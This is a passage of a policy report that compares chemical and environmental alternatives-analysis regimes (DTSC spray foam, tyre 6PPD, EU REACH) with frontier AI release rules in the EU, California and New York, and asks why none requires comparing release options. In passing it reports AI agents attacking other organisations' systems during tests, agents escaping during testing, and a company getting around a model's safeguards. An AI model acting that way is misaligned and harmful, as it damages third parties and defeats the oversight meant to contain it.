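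The manufacturers filed an abridged analysis in August 2019. DTSC's *Public Workshop on Regulatory Responses for Spray Polyurethane Foam Systems* (2023) summarises the options they considered:

- They treated other kinds of insulation as outside the scope of the analysis.
- They found little information on the ingredients or performance of sprayed insulation made without MDI.
- They found few ways to reduce workers' exposure to MDI, and judged none of them workable.

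DTSC accepted a revised version of the analysis in February 2021. *The California Department of Toxic Substances Control Approves the Spray Polyurethane Foam* (2021), by Gradient, the consultancy that wrote the analysis, says that 17 companies submitted it.

The industry was fighting the listing in court at the same time. *Abridged Alternatives Analysis Report for Two-component Low- and High-pressure Spray Polyurethane Foam* (2020), the revised report, bears the name of the American Chemistry Council, a trade group that had sued DTSC in the month of the first submission. One claim in the lawsuits was that DTSC had broken CEQA, California's environmental review law, by listing the foam. DTSC suspended its work until it won in April 2023.

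DTSC's *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2023) proposed safety information, compulsory training for users, and $8 million for research into safer foams. DTSC issued its final decision in October 2025, and Inside EPA's *States* reports that it included a "scaled back" research payment. DTSC's *California Environmental Quality Act Notice of Exemption* explains that, under the final rules, buyers must confirm that the people applying the foam have received training or will receive it before they start.

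The manufacturers still dispute the decision. In *California Delivers Some News*, Brady (2025), president of the foam maker Huntsman Building Solutions, says the industry regards the research fee as an unlawful tax. He puts the fee at two cents per pound of foam, with a target of about $4 million. His company planned to collect the fee but hold the money in escrow until the dispute was over.

Brady also says it is no surprise that nobody has found a replacement for MDI that performs as well. But the manufacturers had excluded other insulation from the analysis, including a builder's most obvious alternatives, such as fibreglass, because foam seals gaps that fibreglass leaves open. Even with that reason, the exclusion makes "no alternative" a weaker finding than it sounds, as a narrow statement of purpose does under NEPA.

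The case took more than seven years from listing to final decision. The lawsuit caused much of the delay, though DTSC also took about 18 months after the first submission to reach a version it would accept. The foam still contains MDI, but the safety information, training and research funding changed.

When DTSC explained its proposed research payment, it estimated that the second stage of a normal analysis would cost about $150,000 per company. That would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

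### What the programme has changed

DTSC has received few analyses for a programme of this age. Gradient counted the spray foam report as the second that DTSC had approved, more than seven years after the rules took effect. DTSC's *Safer Consumer Products Program Joint Legislative Hearing Factsheet 2026* (2026) reports nine initial listings covering more than 50 combinations of product and chemical, and describes the spray foam measures as the first regulatory responses.

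The other early analysis, of paint stripper, named a possible replacement for methylene chloride, although DTSC found the first-stage report deficient, according to HBW Insight's *California Safer Products Reg Produces Mixed Bag Of First-Time Alternative Analysis Findings*. Analyses under the same programme can therefore identify a possible substitute for one product and none for another.

DTSC claims much larger effects from the listings themselves. It estimates that listing carpets and fabric treatments kept up to 250,000 pounds a year of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, out of homes and workplaces, and that listing paint strippers cut methylene chloride by up to 1.3 million pounds a year. These are DTSC's own upper estimates, and other causes contributed. Large retailers were already dropping methylene chloride strippers by the end of 2018, and the federal government banned their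 sale to consumers in 2019. Even so, companies have a good reason to change a product if that lets them avoid an analysis.

The tyre industry shows how long a search for an alternative can take even when everyone agrees on the problem. Tyre makers add a chemical called 6PPD to stop rubber from cracking, but it reacts with ozone to form a compound that kills coho salmon. DTSC listed tyres with 6PPD in October 2023, and the industry filed its first report the following March (USTMA, *6PPD and Tire Manufacturing*). DTSC accepted a revised version in August 2024.

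That version identified seven candidates for further study. USTMA's *Tire Manufacturers Consortium 6PPD Alternatives Analysis Report Receives Notice Compliance* gives 19 August 2026 as the deadline for the second stage. A year before the deadline, the manufacturers were still considering 24 candidates, including the original seven, and had not begun the economic analysis, according to USTMA (2025). Traces of 6PPD in the samples had also caused problems in some early toxicity tests. In August 2026 the chemical supplier Flexsys (2026) announced that it had narrowed its own search for a replacement to two molecules, which federal scientists would now test.

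California has since given DTSC the power to skip the alternatives analysis and regulate a product directly. DTSC has used that power to propose a ban on cleaning products that contain hydrofluoric acid, which can cause fatal injuries. Waiting several years for manufacturers to compare options would be hard to defend for a product this dangerous.

### Authorisation under REACH

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, is stricter. Once the European Commission puts a substance on the authorisation list, companies may not use or sell it after a set date unless the Commission authorises that use. REACH is therefore also a permit system, but its permits cover what a company does with a chemical rather than what it builds on land.

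An applicant must submit an analysis of alternatives that covers their risks and their technical and economic feasibility. An applicant that finds a suitable alternative must also submit a substitution plan with a timetable for switching. The European Chemicals Agency invites outsiders to suggest other options, and two of its expert committees assess the application. The Commission decides after the member states vote.

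REACH combines an acceptability test with a comparison of alternatives. If the applicant shows that it can keep exposure below a safe level, the Commission must authorise the use even if a safer substance exists. For substances with no known safe level, including many that cause cancer, the Commission can authorise a use only if the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative is available.

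This split matters for AI. Under the Code of Practice, developers set their own limits for acceptable risk, but nobody has established a safe level for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. By the logic of REACH, a comparison of alternatives is most useful in such cases.

Two lead-based pigments, one yellow and one red, became the leading test of the rule. The Canadian company Dominion Colour applied in 2013 to keep selling them for paints and plastics, including road markings. During the consultation, other companies said that safer pigments were already on the market. The Commission granted the authorisation in September 2016, but limited it to cases where users needed the pigments' performance.

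Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation because the Commission had not properly established that there were no alternatives. The court reasoned that the Commission had in effect admitted this by leaving customers to decide whether they needed the pigments. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in February 2021, more than seven years after the application.

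The ruling also covered substitutes that exist in general but are not yet feasible for the applicant. In that situation, the company can still receive an authorisation if it submits a substitution plan.

The pigment case is unusual because the Commission has granted the great majority of the several hundred applications that companies have filed since 2013. Applications for chromium compounds, which are common in metal plating, have put particular strain on the system. In April 2025 the Chemicals Agency proposed replacing case-by-case authorisation of these compounds with general restrictions.

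### What would carry over to AI models

The table shows how much force each of the five regimes gives to a comparison once someone has made it.

| Regime | Who writes the comparison | Who judges it | If a less harmful alternative exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEQA | The public agency, often with consultants | The same agency, then the courts | The agency should not approve the original if the alternative is feasible |
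| SEQRA | The applicant or the agency | The agency, then the courts | The agency must prefer it as far as practicable |
| EU environmental assessment | The developer | A national or local authority | The authority must take it into account |
| Safer Consumer Products | The manufacturer | DTSC | DTSC may restrict the product or end its sale |
| REACH | The applicant | The Chemicals Agency's committees, then the Commission | The Commission must refuse, unless exposure is safe or the applicant cannot yet switch |

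The Safer Consumer Products programme is the closest legal model for AI. It applies to private companies even when they need no permit, and the manufacturer pays for an analysis that a public agency can reject. The agency chooses which products need an analysis, so most companies never have to write one. A computing threshold could similarly limit which AI companies must write one, and the laws in California, New York and the EU already contain such a threshold.

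The chemical rules are less helpful for deciding what a developer should compare. A foam maker knows that its product has to insulate a building, and a tyre maker can test whether a new additive stops cracking, so each can look for another substance that does the same job. A frontier model has many uses, and customers may discover important ones only after its release. If it can do something that no earlier system could, it may have no substitute.

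This problem matters less when the alternatives are different ways of releasing the same model. The model does the same work whether it is released in March or June, and the developer can estimate what users would lose by waiting. Many would lose little, because they could keep using the previous model. New York's categories of timing, scale and use fit this comparison better than a search for a replacement chemical does.

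Seventeen foam companies could share one analysis of alternatives because they sold similar products with the same hazardous ingredient. AI developers would probably each have to write their own, because they compete on capabilities that they keep secret before launch and each model may behave differently.

AI developers would also have to compare alternatives faster. Foam and tyre makers spent years on the analysis while their products stayed on sale, but an AI developer may replace its leading model within months. An analysis that took years would come after most of the model's effects, so the developer would have to finish it in weeks, before release.

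## What the EU, California and New York require before release

The EU and California already require frontier developers to document a model's risks around the time they release it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The same documents could include a comparison of release options. Like NEPA, a law requiring that comparison would name the options a developer must consider, set a baseline to compare them with, and make the developer finish the comparison before choosing. None of the three AI regimes does all of this, though the EU's comes closest.

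### The EU's rule for going ahead

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties in Article 55(1) of the AI Act that bear on release as testing a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assessing and reducing its risks. Article 55(1) sets no level at which the risks become too high, and it does not mention releasing the model on another date or in another form. The idea that a risk can be "acceptable" comes from the Code of Practice.

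Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned the article into a process with four steps. A signatory must complete it before placing a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. It analyses each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
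4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

All four steps concern one model and one plan for releasing it. The process ends as soon as the signatory can answer yes at the third step.

Measure 4.1 sets the rules for that answer. For each main risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might be "can guide a biology graduate through growing a known virus". The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later, or users find a way around the safeguards. Similarly, an engineer who calculates that a bridge can hold 40 tonnes might post a limit of 30.

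The baseline here is a fixed line that the signatory has drawn, not a description of what would happen under another plan. The tiers must also be based on the model's capabilities, though a signatory may add estimates of risk. A model has the same capabilities whether its developer offers it to everyone or to 50 laboratories, so two very different release plans can fall into the same tier.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The signatory has some choice among these responses, but only after the model has failed the test, and any response that brings the risk back under the limit is enough.

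Measure 5.1 lists staged release as one of eight examples of safeguards. A signatory could offer the model only to vetted users at first, widen access as evidence comes in, or withhold the files that would let anyone run a copy. But it can instead choose another safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and if that makes the risk acceptable, it never has to consider staged release.

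### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions that would undermine that justification, and a description of how the signatory decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any influence. A company could meet the requirement to describe its decision by identifying the committee that met, the test results it saw and the executive who signed off, without listing the options the committee rejected.

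Two other parts of the report contain comparisons. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. Under Measure 7.1, it describes the versions it plans to release and how their risks differ. A company that plans to sell a full version to hospitals and a limited one to the public must describe both, but one that plans to sell the full version to everyone doesn't have to describe a limited one.

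The signatory must do its assessment before release, but the AI Office may see the result later. The signatory must normally give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version containing the justification without delay. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either document, so customers may have used a model for three weeks before officials read the complete analysis.

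### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission can also step in itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
- It can request measures to reduce a risk, if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
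- It can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The clause on restriction and recall sets no condition of its own for when it applies. Read alone, it might let the Commission seek a narrower release from a provider that had met every duty, simply because a narrower release would be better. But a recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the means of enforcing compliance, which suggests that the Commission could not do this.

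The EU's general principle of proportionality would also limit the Commission. When several measures would solve a problem, an EU institution has to choose the one that burdens the company least. Officials would therefore compare possible measures, but to find the lightest one that works. An analysis of alternatives could instead show that a slightly heavier measure would prevent much more harm.

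Before making a request, the AI Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the provider can offer commitments at this stage, which the Commission can make binding. A provider might offer a staged release this way, but only to settle a concern the Commission had already raised.

After AI agents run by OpenAI attacked other organisations' systems during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Its only formal steps so far have been to send providers questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first set to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The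 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and says that unsatisfactory answers can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model itself.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. The August questions had covered outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. As she described them, neither set covered other ways of releasing a model.

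*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Virkkunen herself was more cautious in November, saying that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). No request under Article 93 was publicly known by early December.

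A recall only takes a model off the market, so it would do little about agents that escape during testing. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that four members of the European Parliament say the Act does not cover testing. The Commission replies that it can apply the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

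Journalists asked Regnier about a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of frontier models. According to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, he answered that the EU welcomes AI services that comply fully with the Act, and that companies must prove their services are safe. On this view of the Commission's role, delaying a release matters only if the model would fail to meet those requirements today.

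### California's framework and report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is looser than the Code. A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Three of them, in subdivisions (a)(2) to (a)(4), bear directly on release:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
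- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company

The last of these is the only place where California's rules on frameworks mention the decision itself. The developer must describe how it reviews its evidence when it decides, but it can choose any method. The section doesn't set a threshold or specify what should happen when a model crosses one. A developer could simply write in its framework that senior staff will look at the results and make a judgment. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a signatory to have a rule for stopping and to follow it.

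Developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised to compare three release dates for every new model, the Attorney General could seek a penalty when it skipped a comparison. A company that made no such promise would not face that risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep comparisons out of the framework. A company could also delete its promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

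Subdivision (c) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with the model's release date, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and basic facts such as the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers don't have to disclose whether they considered a different release date.

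The developer can publish all this "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders may have no chance to suggest another option before release. The commenters in the tritium case had that chance because they saw a draft months before the decision. California also lets developers redact parts of the report to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

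### New York's version

The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's. Section 1421(1) covers the same ten topics and requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York official could use those words to reject a vague framework. Section 1421(3) requires the same transparency report by the same deadline.

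New York will still prohibit some deployments, because section 1428 requires a company to file a disclosure statement and pay towards the regulator's costs before it can deploy a frontier model in the state. A company can meet both requirements whatever the model's risks.

Both the report and the ban depend on what counts as deployment. In New York, making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A staged release therefore counts as deployment from the first paying customer, and the report is due then. If the company later opens the same model to everyone, it doesn't clearly need a second report unless it has substantially modified the model. In the EU, a material change in how people use a model can require a signatory of the Code to update its Model Report. Staged releases therefore get closer attention under the Code,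 and officials can see whether the assumptions behind the first stage still hold at the second.

### Two release plans that both pass

An invented example shows what these clauses leave out. Suppose a developer has trained a model with strong skills in biology. The developer's limit, with a safety margin already built in, is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model in its first year for an attack that kills 100,000 people. It could release the model in March in either of two ways:

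- **Open plan.** Everyone gets every function at once. The risk is 8 in 10,000, which amounts to 80 expected deaths.
- **Staged plan.** Everyone gets the model, but for the first year only verified laboratories can use it for advanced virology. The risk is 1 in 10,000, or 10 expected deaths, and the company loses $20 million in sales.

Both plans pass. The staged plan avoids 70 expected deaths for less than $290,000 each, so almost anyone who compared the two plans would prefer it. But the developer has prepared only the open plan. The table covers the clauses that might make the developer notice the staged one.

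| Clause | What the developer must do | Does the staged plan come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Measure 4.1 | Check the open plan's risks against its own limit | No |
| Code, Measure 4.2 | Withhold or restrict the model if it fails | No, because it passes |
| Code, Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that keep the risks acceptable | Only as an example of a safeguard |
| Code, Measure 7.1 | Describe the versions it is going to release | No |
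| Code, Measure 7.2 | Justify the risks and explain how it decided | Only if someone in the company had raised it |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Respond to a request from the Commission | Only if the Commission or the developer proposes it |
| California, section 22757.12(a); New York, section 1421(1) | Follow its own published framework | Only if the framework calls for it |
| California, section 22757.12(c); New York, section 1421(3) | Publish the date, restrictions and risk summaries | No |

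If the open plan's risk is slightly higher, at 11 in 10,000, the model fails, and the Code requires the developer to look for safeguards. Staged access is one, but the developer could instead add a filter that lowers the risk to 9 in 10,000. It could then release the model openly, at nine times the risk of the staged plan.

Real estimates of such risks are far less precise than these. The Code allows for this by accepting a score such as "moderate" in place of a probability. But if the developer rated both plans "moderate", its report would not show that one was eight times as dangerous as the other.

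A responsible company might think of the staged plan on its own, and its insurers or staff might insist on it, but the law would not have required the company to consider it.

### Reading a comparison into the rules

A lawyer for the AI Office could still argue that the developer had to consider the staged plan. Her best starting point would be Article 55(1) of the Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and doesn't allow them to stop at a limit they set themselves. The Code's objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Samwald et al.). A developer could therefore follow the Code and still do too little to comply with the Act.

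She could also find support in the Code. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards, a word the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An appendix lists "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of such risk. A developer can hardly judge how much risk its release strategy adds without considering a different one. And if a cheap change would remove seven-eighths of the risk, it is natural to call it necessary.

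The text of the Code makes this hard to defend. Measure 5.1 implements Commitment 5, under which the purpose of the safeguards is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. If the open plan already achieves that, staging isn't necessary for the purpose. Under Commitment 4, signatories also use the acceptability test to decide whether to proceed, and the Code lists no further condition.

Two of the Code's recitals do less to require an analysis of alternatives than they first appear to. Under the recital on proportionality, assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. The recital applies this principle to the degree of scrutiny and the level of detail in a developer's documents, so it does not require a precaution just because it is cheap and effective. A developer would have to study a dangerous model more closely, but would not have to study an alternative plan.

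The other recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Under the Commission's general guidance of 2000, decision-makers who apply this principle should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. The Code applies the principle more narrowly, advising signatories to consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Following this advice might lead a developer to add a risk to its list, but would not require it to consider another release option.

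The argument from Article 55 is therefore the strongest, but even if it succeeded, it would not require an analysis of alternatives. The developer would have to reduce risk further, which it could do with any strong safeguard. It would not have to describe what users would gain or lose under each plan, or what would happen if it released nothing. The AI Office could ask for more in guidance. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting urged the office to issue guidance as the field changes. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

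In California, the same argument would have to rest on the word "adequacy", and the section leaves the developer to define what counts as adequate. New York's bill gives the argument a little more support, because the legislature declares in the opening findings that safety will partly depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. In an ordinary negligence case, a court deciding whether someone took due care often considers whether a safer course was available at reasonable cost, and the choice between the two plans raises the same question.

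But the Attorney General cannot enforce the findings, because ignoring them is not one of the violations she can penalise. The bill leaves duties under other laws in place, so a victim's lawyer might still ask in a negligence suit why the company rejected a staged release, but only after someone had been hurt.

### Later state laws and federal proposals

Newer proposals mostly add outside reviewers. Under Illinois's SB 315, for example, an independent auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, and will look for a comparison of alternatives only if the developer promised one there. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification is also pass/fail, so two release plans could both qualify without being compared.

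The federal government has set up its own review without a statute. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, provides for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that companies take part voluntarily and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Officials may compare release options, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

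The government has also stopped a release without a published test or a comparison. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The administration lifted the restrictions after a shutdown that De Mooy puts at 19 days. According to Sexton, it never explained what had made the model safe.

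Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, wants Congress to replace such decisions with compulsory vetting. Before launch, an independent reviewer would decide only whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not be released to the public. This is an acceptability test with a stronger reviewer than the EU's. He would also require every developer to give access first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, which would make one kind of staged release mandatory for all frontier models. That requirement would have caught the open plan in the example above, but only by luck, because power companies are not the users who need early access to virology.

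The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July relies on private auditors called independent verification organisations. According to Sexton, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the Great American AI Act, a related draft, would require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model, though Trahan has reworked the FRONTIER Act since Sexton wrote.

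De Mooy comes nearest to proposing a list of options. She would have every federal review end in one of five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Reviewers would have to give written reasons tied to published standards, and the developer could go ahead if the reviewers ran out of time. These outcomes cover most of a developer's choices. But a reviewer could still go down the list and stop at the first outcome that met the standard, which for the hypothetical biology model would be an open release. She would not have to explain why limited deployment was worse unless the rules also required her to describe the effects of the outcomes she rejected.

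## Why the comparison is missing

No known published record shows a drafter of the EU, California or New York rules considering and rejecting a duty to compare release options. The reasons for its absence therefore have to be inferred from what the drafters wrote, deleted and said about related duties. Six explanations are plausible. The evidence is best for the EU's Code of Practice, because its drafters published their drafts with notes on many of the changes.

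### What changed between drafts of the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the Code after the European Commission appointed them to lead its working groups. They received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required a Model Report to match what the company had used internally to make its decision. A company whose managers had debated a staged release and rejected it might have had to show the AI Office that debate. Some respondents called the rule onerous and warned that legal departments might make staff get strict approval before researching systemic risks. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rule with a request for the reasoning that justified the decision. These objections are the closest the drafts come to a stated reason for leaving rejected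 options out of the report, though they were about paperwork and its side effects.

The second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, also came closest to weighing options against each other. It encouraged signatories to consider the potential benefits of deploying a model and, when choosing safeguards, "any benefits lost by the implementation of mitigations". A company that followed this advice would have crudely compared releasing a model with not releasing it, and using a safeguard with not using it. But the advice was voluntary. It also covered only the benefits of release, so companies would probably have used it more often to justify releasing a model than to justify waiting.

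The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, no longer included the line about lost benefits. The experts' note on changes to that part of the Code doesn't mention the deletion. They had also strengthened a different duty, so that signatories had to decide whether an acceptable risk "nonetheless warrants additional mitigation" before they went ahead. Signatories also had to use "best efforts" to release in stages where this was necessary to control the risk.

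This would have mattered in the earlier example of the biology model. The open plan would have stayed within the developer's limit, but the developer would still have had to ask whether to do more. Limiting access to vetted users was the first staging practice on the draft's list, so the developer might well have thought of the staged plan. But it would not have had to compare the two plans' benefits or describe what would happen without a release.

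The final Code has no such step. Under the third draft, signatories were also to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate", but the final commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, omits those words.

The experts' reason for removing this duty is not documented. Companies and trade groups were pressing for a simpler Code at the time. For example, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticized provisions as "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". That criticism is consistent with the deletion but doesn't prove that lobbying caused it.

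### No government approval to review

A review like NEPA's applies only to an agency's decision, and the release of an AI model ordinarily doesn't involve one. The second draft of the Code said explicitly that a company had to disclose whether outsiders would have a say in its decisions, but did not need anyone's authorisation.

The absence of an approval step is therefore documented, but there is only weak support for inferring that it led the drafters to leave out a comparison. A law can make a company compare alternatives without requiring a permit, as California's chemical rules do. The Code already regulates the company's own decision to proceed, so its drafters could have added a comparison to that decision.

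The disclosure statement that large developers must file in New York was an even more obvious place for the comparison. Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", but the bill specifies only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Companies renew the statement every two years rather than for each model, so legislators would have had to change the timing.

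### Company policies as the starting point

The laws also follow the policies that AI companies had already written for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the history of these policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed them in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

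Nine of the twelve policies rely on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A company with such a policy has no reason to compare release dates if its model falls below the threshold, and if the model reaches the threshold, the company only needs to add enough safeguards.

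Some of the policies do compare a model with older technology. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice build a known biological weapon, relative to the tools available in 2021. The company can use this to judge whether the model is more dangerous than those tools, but not whether releasing it to fewer people would be better.

The legislatures of California and New York said they were building on these policies. In nearly identical findings, both wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Their remedy was to make disclosure compulsory and more consistent. For the EU, METR prints the Code's rule on risk tiers beside the companies' thresholds, and the two are clearly similar.

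California's legislature also relied on expert advice. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The first principle of the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), is that targeted rules should "balance the technology's benefits and material risks". The legislature repeated this almost word for word in SB 53's findings.

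Bommasani and colleagues addressed that principle to policymakers designing laws, not to developers deciding whether to release a model, though it could be read as support for comparing release options. A legislator could reasonably believe she had already struck the balance by voting for a light law.

The California report also drew its lessons from fields other than environmental review, although California has its own environmental review law. Its main case studies are the early internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and the energy industry, with shorter examples from pesticides, building codes and seat belts. The report recommends transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, which address companies that hide what they know but do less about a company that never studied the alternatives.

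The EU's experts also took existing risk management standards as a model. In their notes to the second draft, they wrote that their main goal for risk assessment was to stay close to those standards. The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk evaluation as comparing the results of an analysis with criteria set in advance, and the Code's acceptability test works the same way.

This well-documented origin in company policies explains why the drafters began with thresholds, but not why nobody added a comparison later. ISO 31000 also advises organisations to weigh the costs and benefits of different ways to treat a risk, so the Code could have taken a comparison from the same source. Legislators went beyond the companies' policies when they wanted to, for example by adding fines and deadlines for reporting incidents.

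Developers' current practices may also keep the comparison out in future. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry consensus best practices". As long as no company compares release options, a regulator can't use that phrase to ask for the comparison. If several large developers began making it, the others would have to explain how they handled the practice.

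### The stronger duties that lawmakers dropped

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was much stricter than SB 53, the law California has now. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Wiener introduced SB 53 the following January, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

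Wiener and his allies probably accepted a weaker second law because they needed the governor's signature. New evidence about the danger does not explain the change. Bommasani and colleagues reported that models had improved rapidly since the veto, and that evidence of weapons risks had grown even in the three months between their draft and their final report in June 2025.

New York went through a similar process more quickly. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The amendments of March 2026 deleted the act's ban on unreasonable risk and a clause that let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

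Lawmakers' decision to give up these duties is documented. But both bans were acceptability tests, which would have required a developer to show that its plan was not unreasonably risky. A developer could have done that without describing another plan, so restoring the bans would not by itself supply the missing comparison.

The original RAISE Act might have allowed judges to ask about safer courses of action, as they do in negligence cases. If someone misused a model to cause a disaster, the harm would have counted against the developer only if, among other conditions, the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through "alternative design", security measures or safety protocols. A lawyer could have argued that a staged release was such a protocol. Although that argument would have come after the disaster, developers who expected to face it would have had a reason to study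 staged release beforehand. The amendments removed that reason along with the Act's ban.

The EU's experts deleted a different kind of duty, which was to consider further safeguards for acceptable risks. Of the dropped duties, only this one applied to a model that had already passed its test, so it is the closest any of the three came to requiring more than acceptability.

### Fear of delay and lost competitiveness

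Newsom's veto message is the clearest evidence that officials worried about holding back the industry. He warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and complained that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings. The second complaint supports comparing release options, since the same model poses different risks in a hospital and on the open internet. Newsom did not suggest such a comparison, and SB 53 doesn't require one.

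The later documents show the same concern. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to avoid a patchwork of rules that would raise developers' costs, and discussed the effect on America's competitiveness. In the EU, the experts dropped a requirement to repeat risk assessments every six months so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work". Legislators who knew NEPA's reputation for delay would have had another reason to avoid anything like it, though no drafter is known to have mentioned NEPA.

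These documents show a general fear of burdens, but not a specific objection to comparing options. The drafters accepted other work that takes time before release. In the third draft of the Code, for example, they suggested that 20 business days would usually be enough for a team to evaluate a model. Comparing three release plans could use many of the same test results and might add little time.

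The largest burdens would also fall on companies that can afford them. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company worried about competition could include the disadvantages of falling behind a rival in its comparison.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

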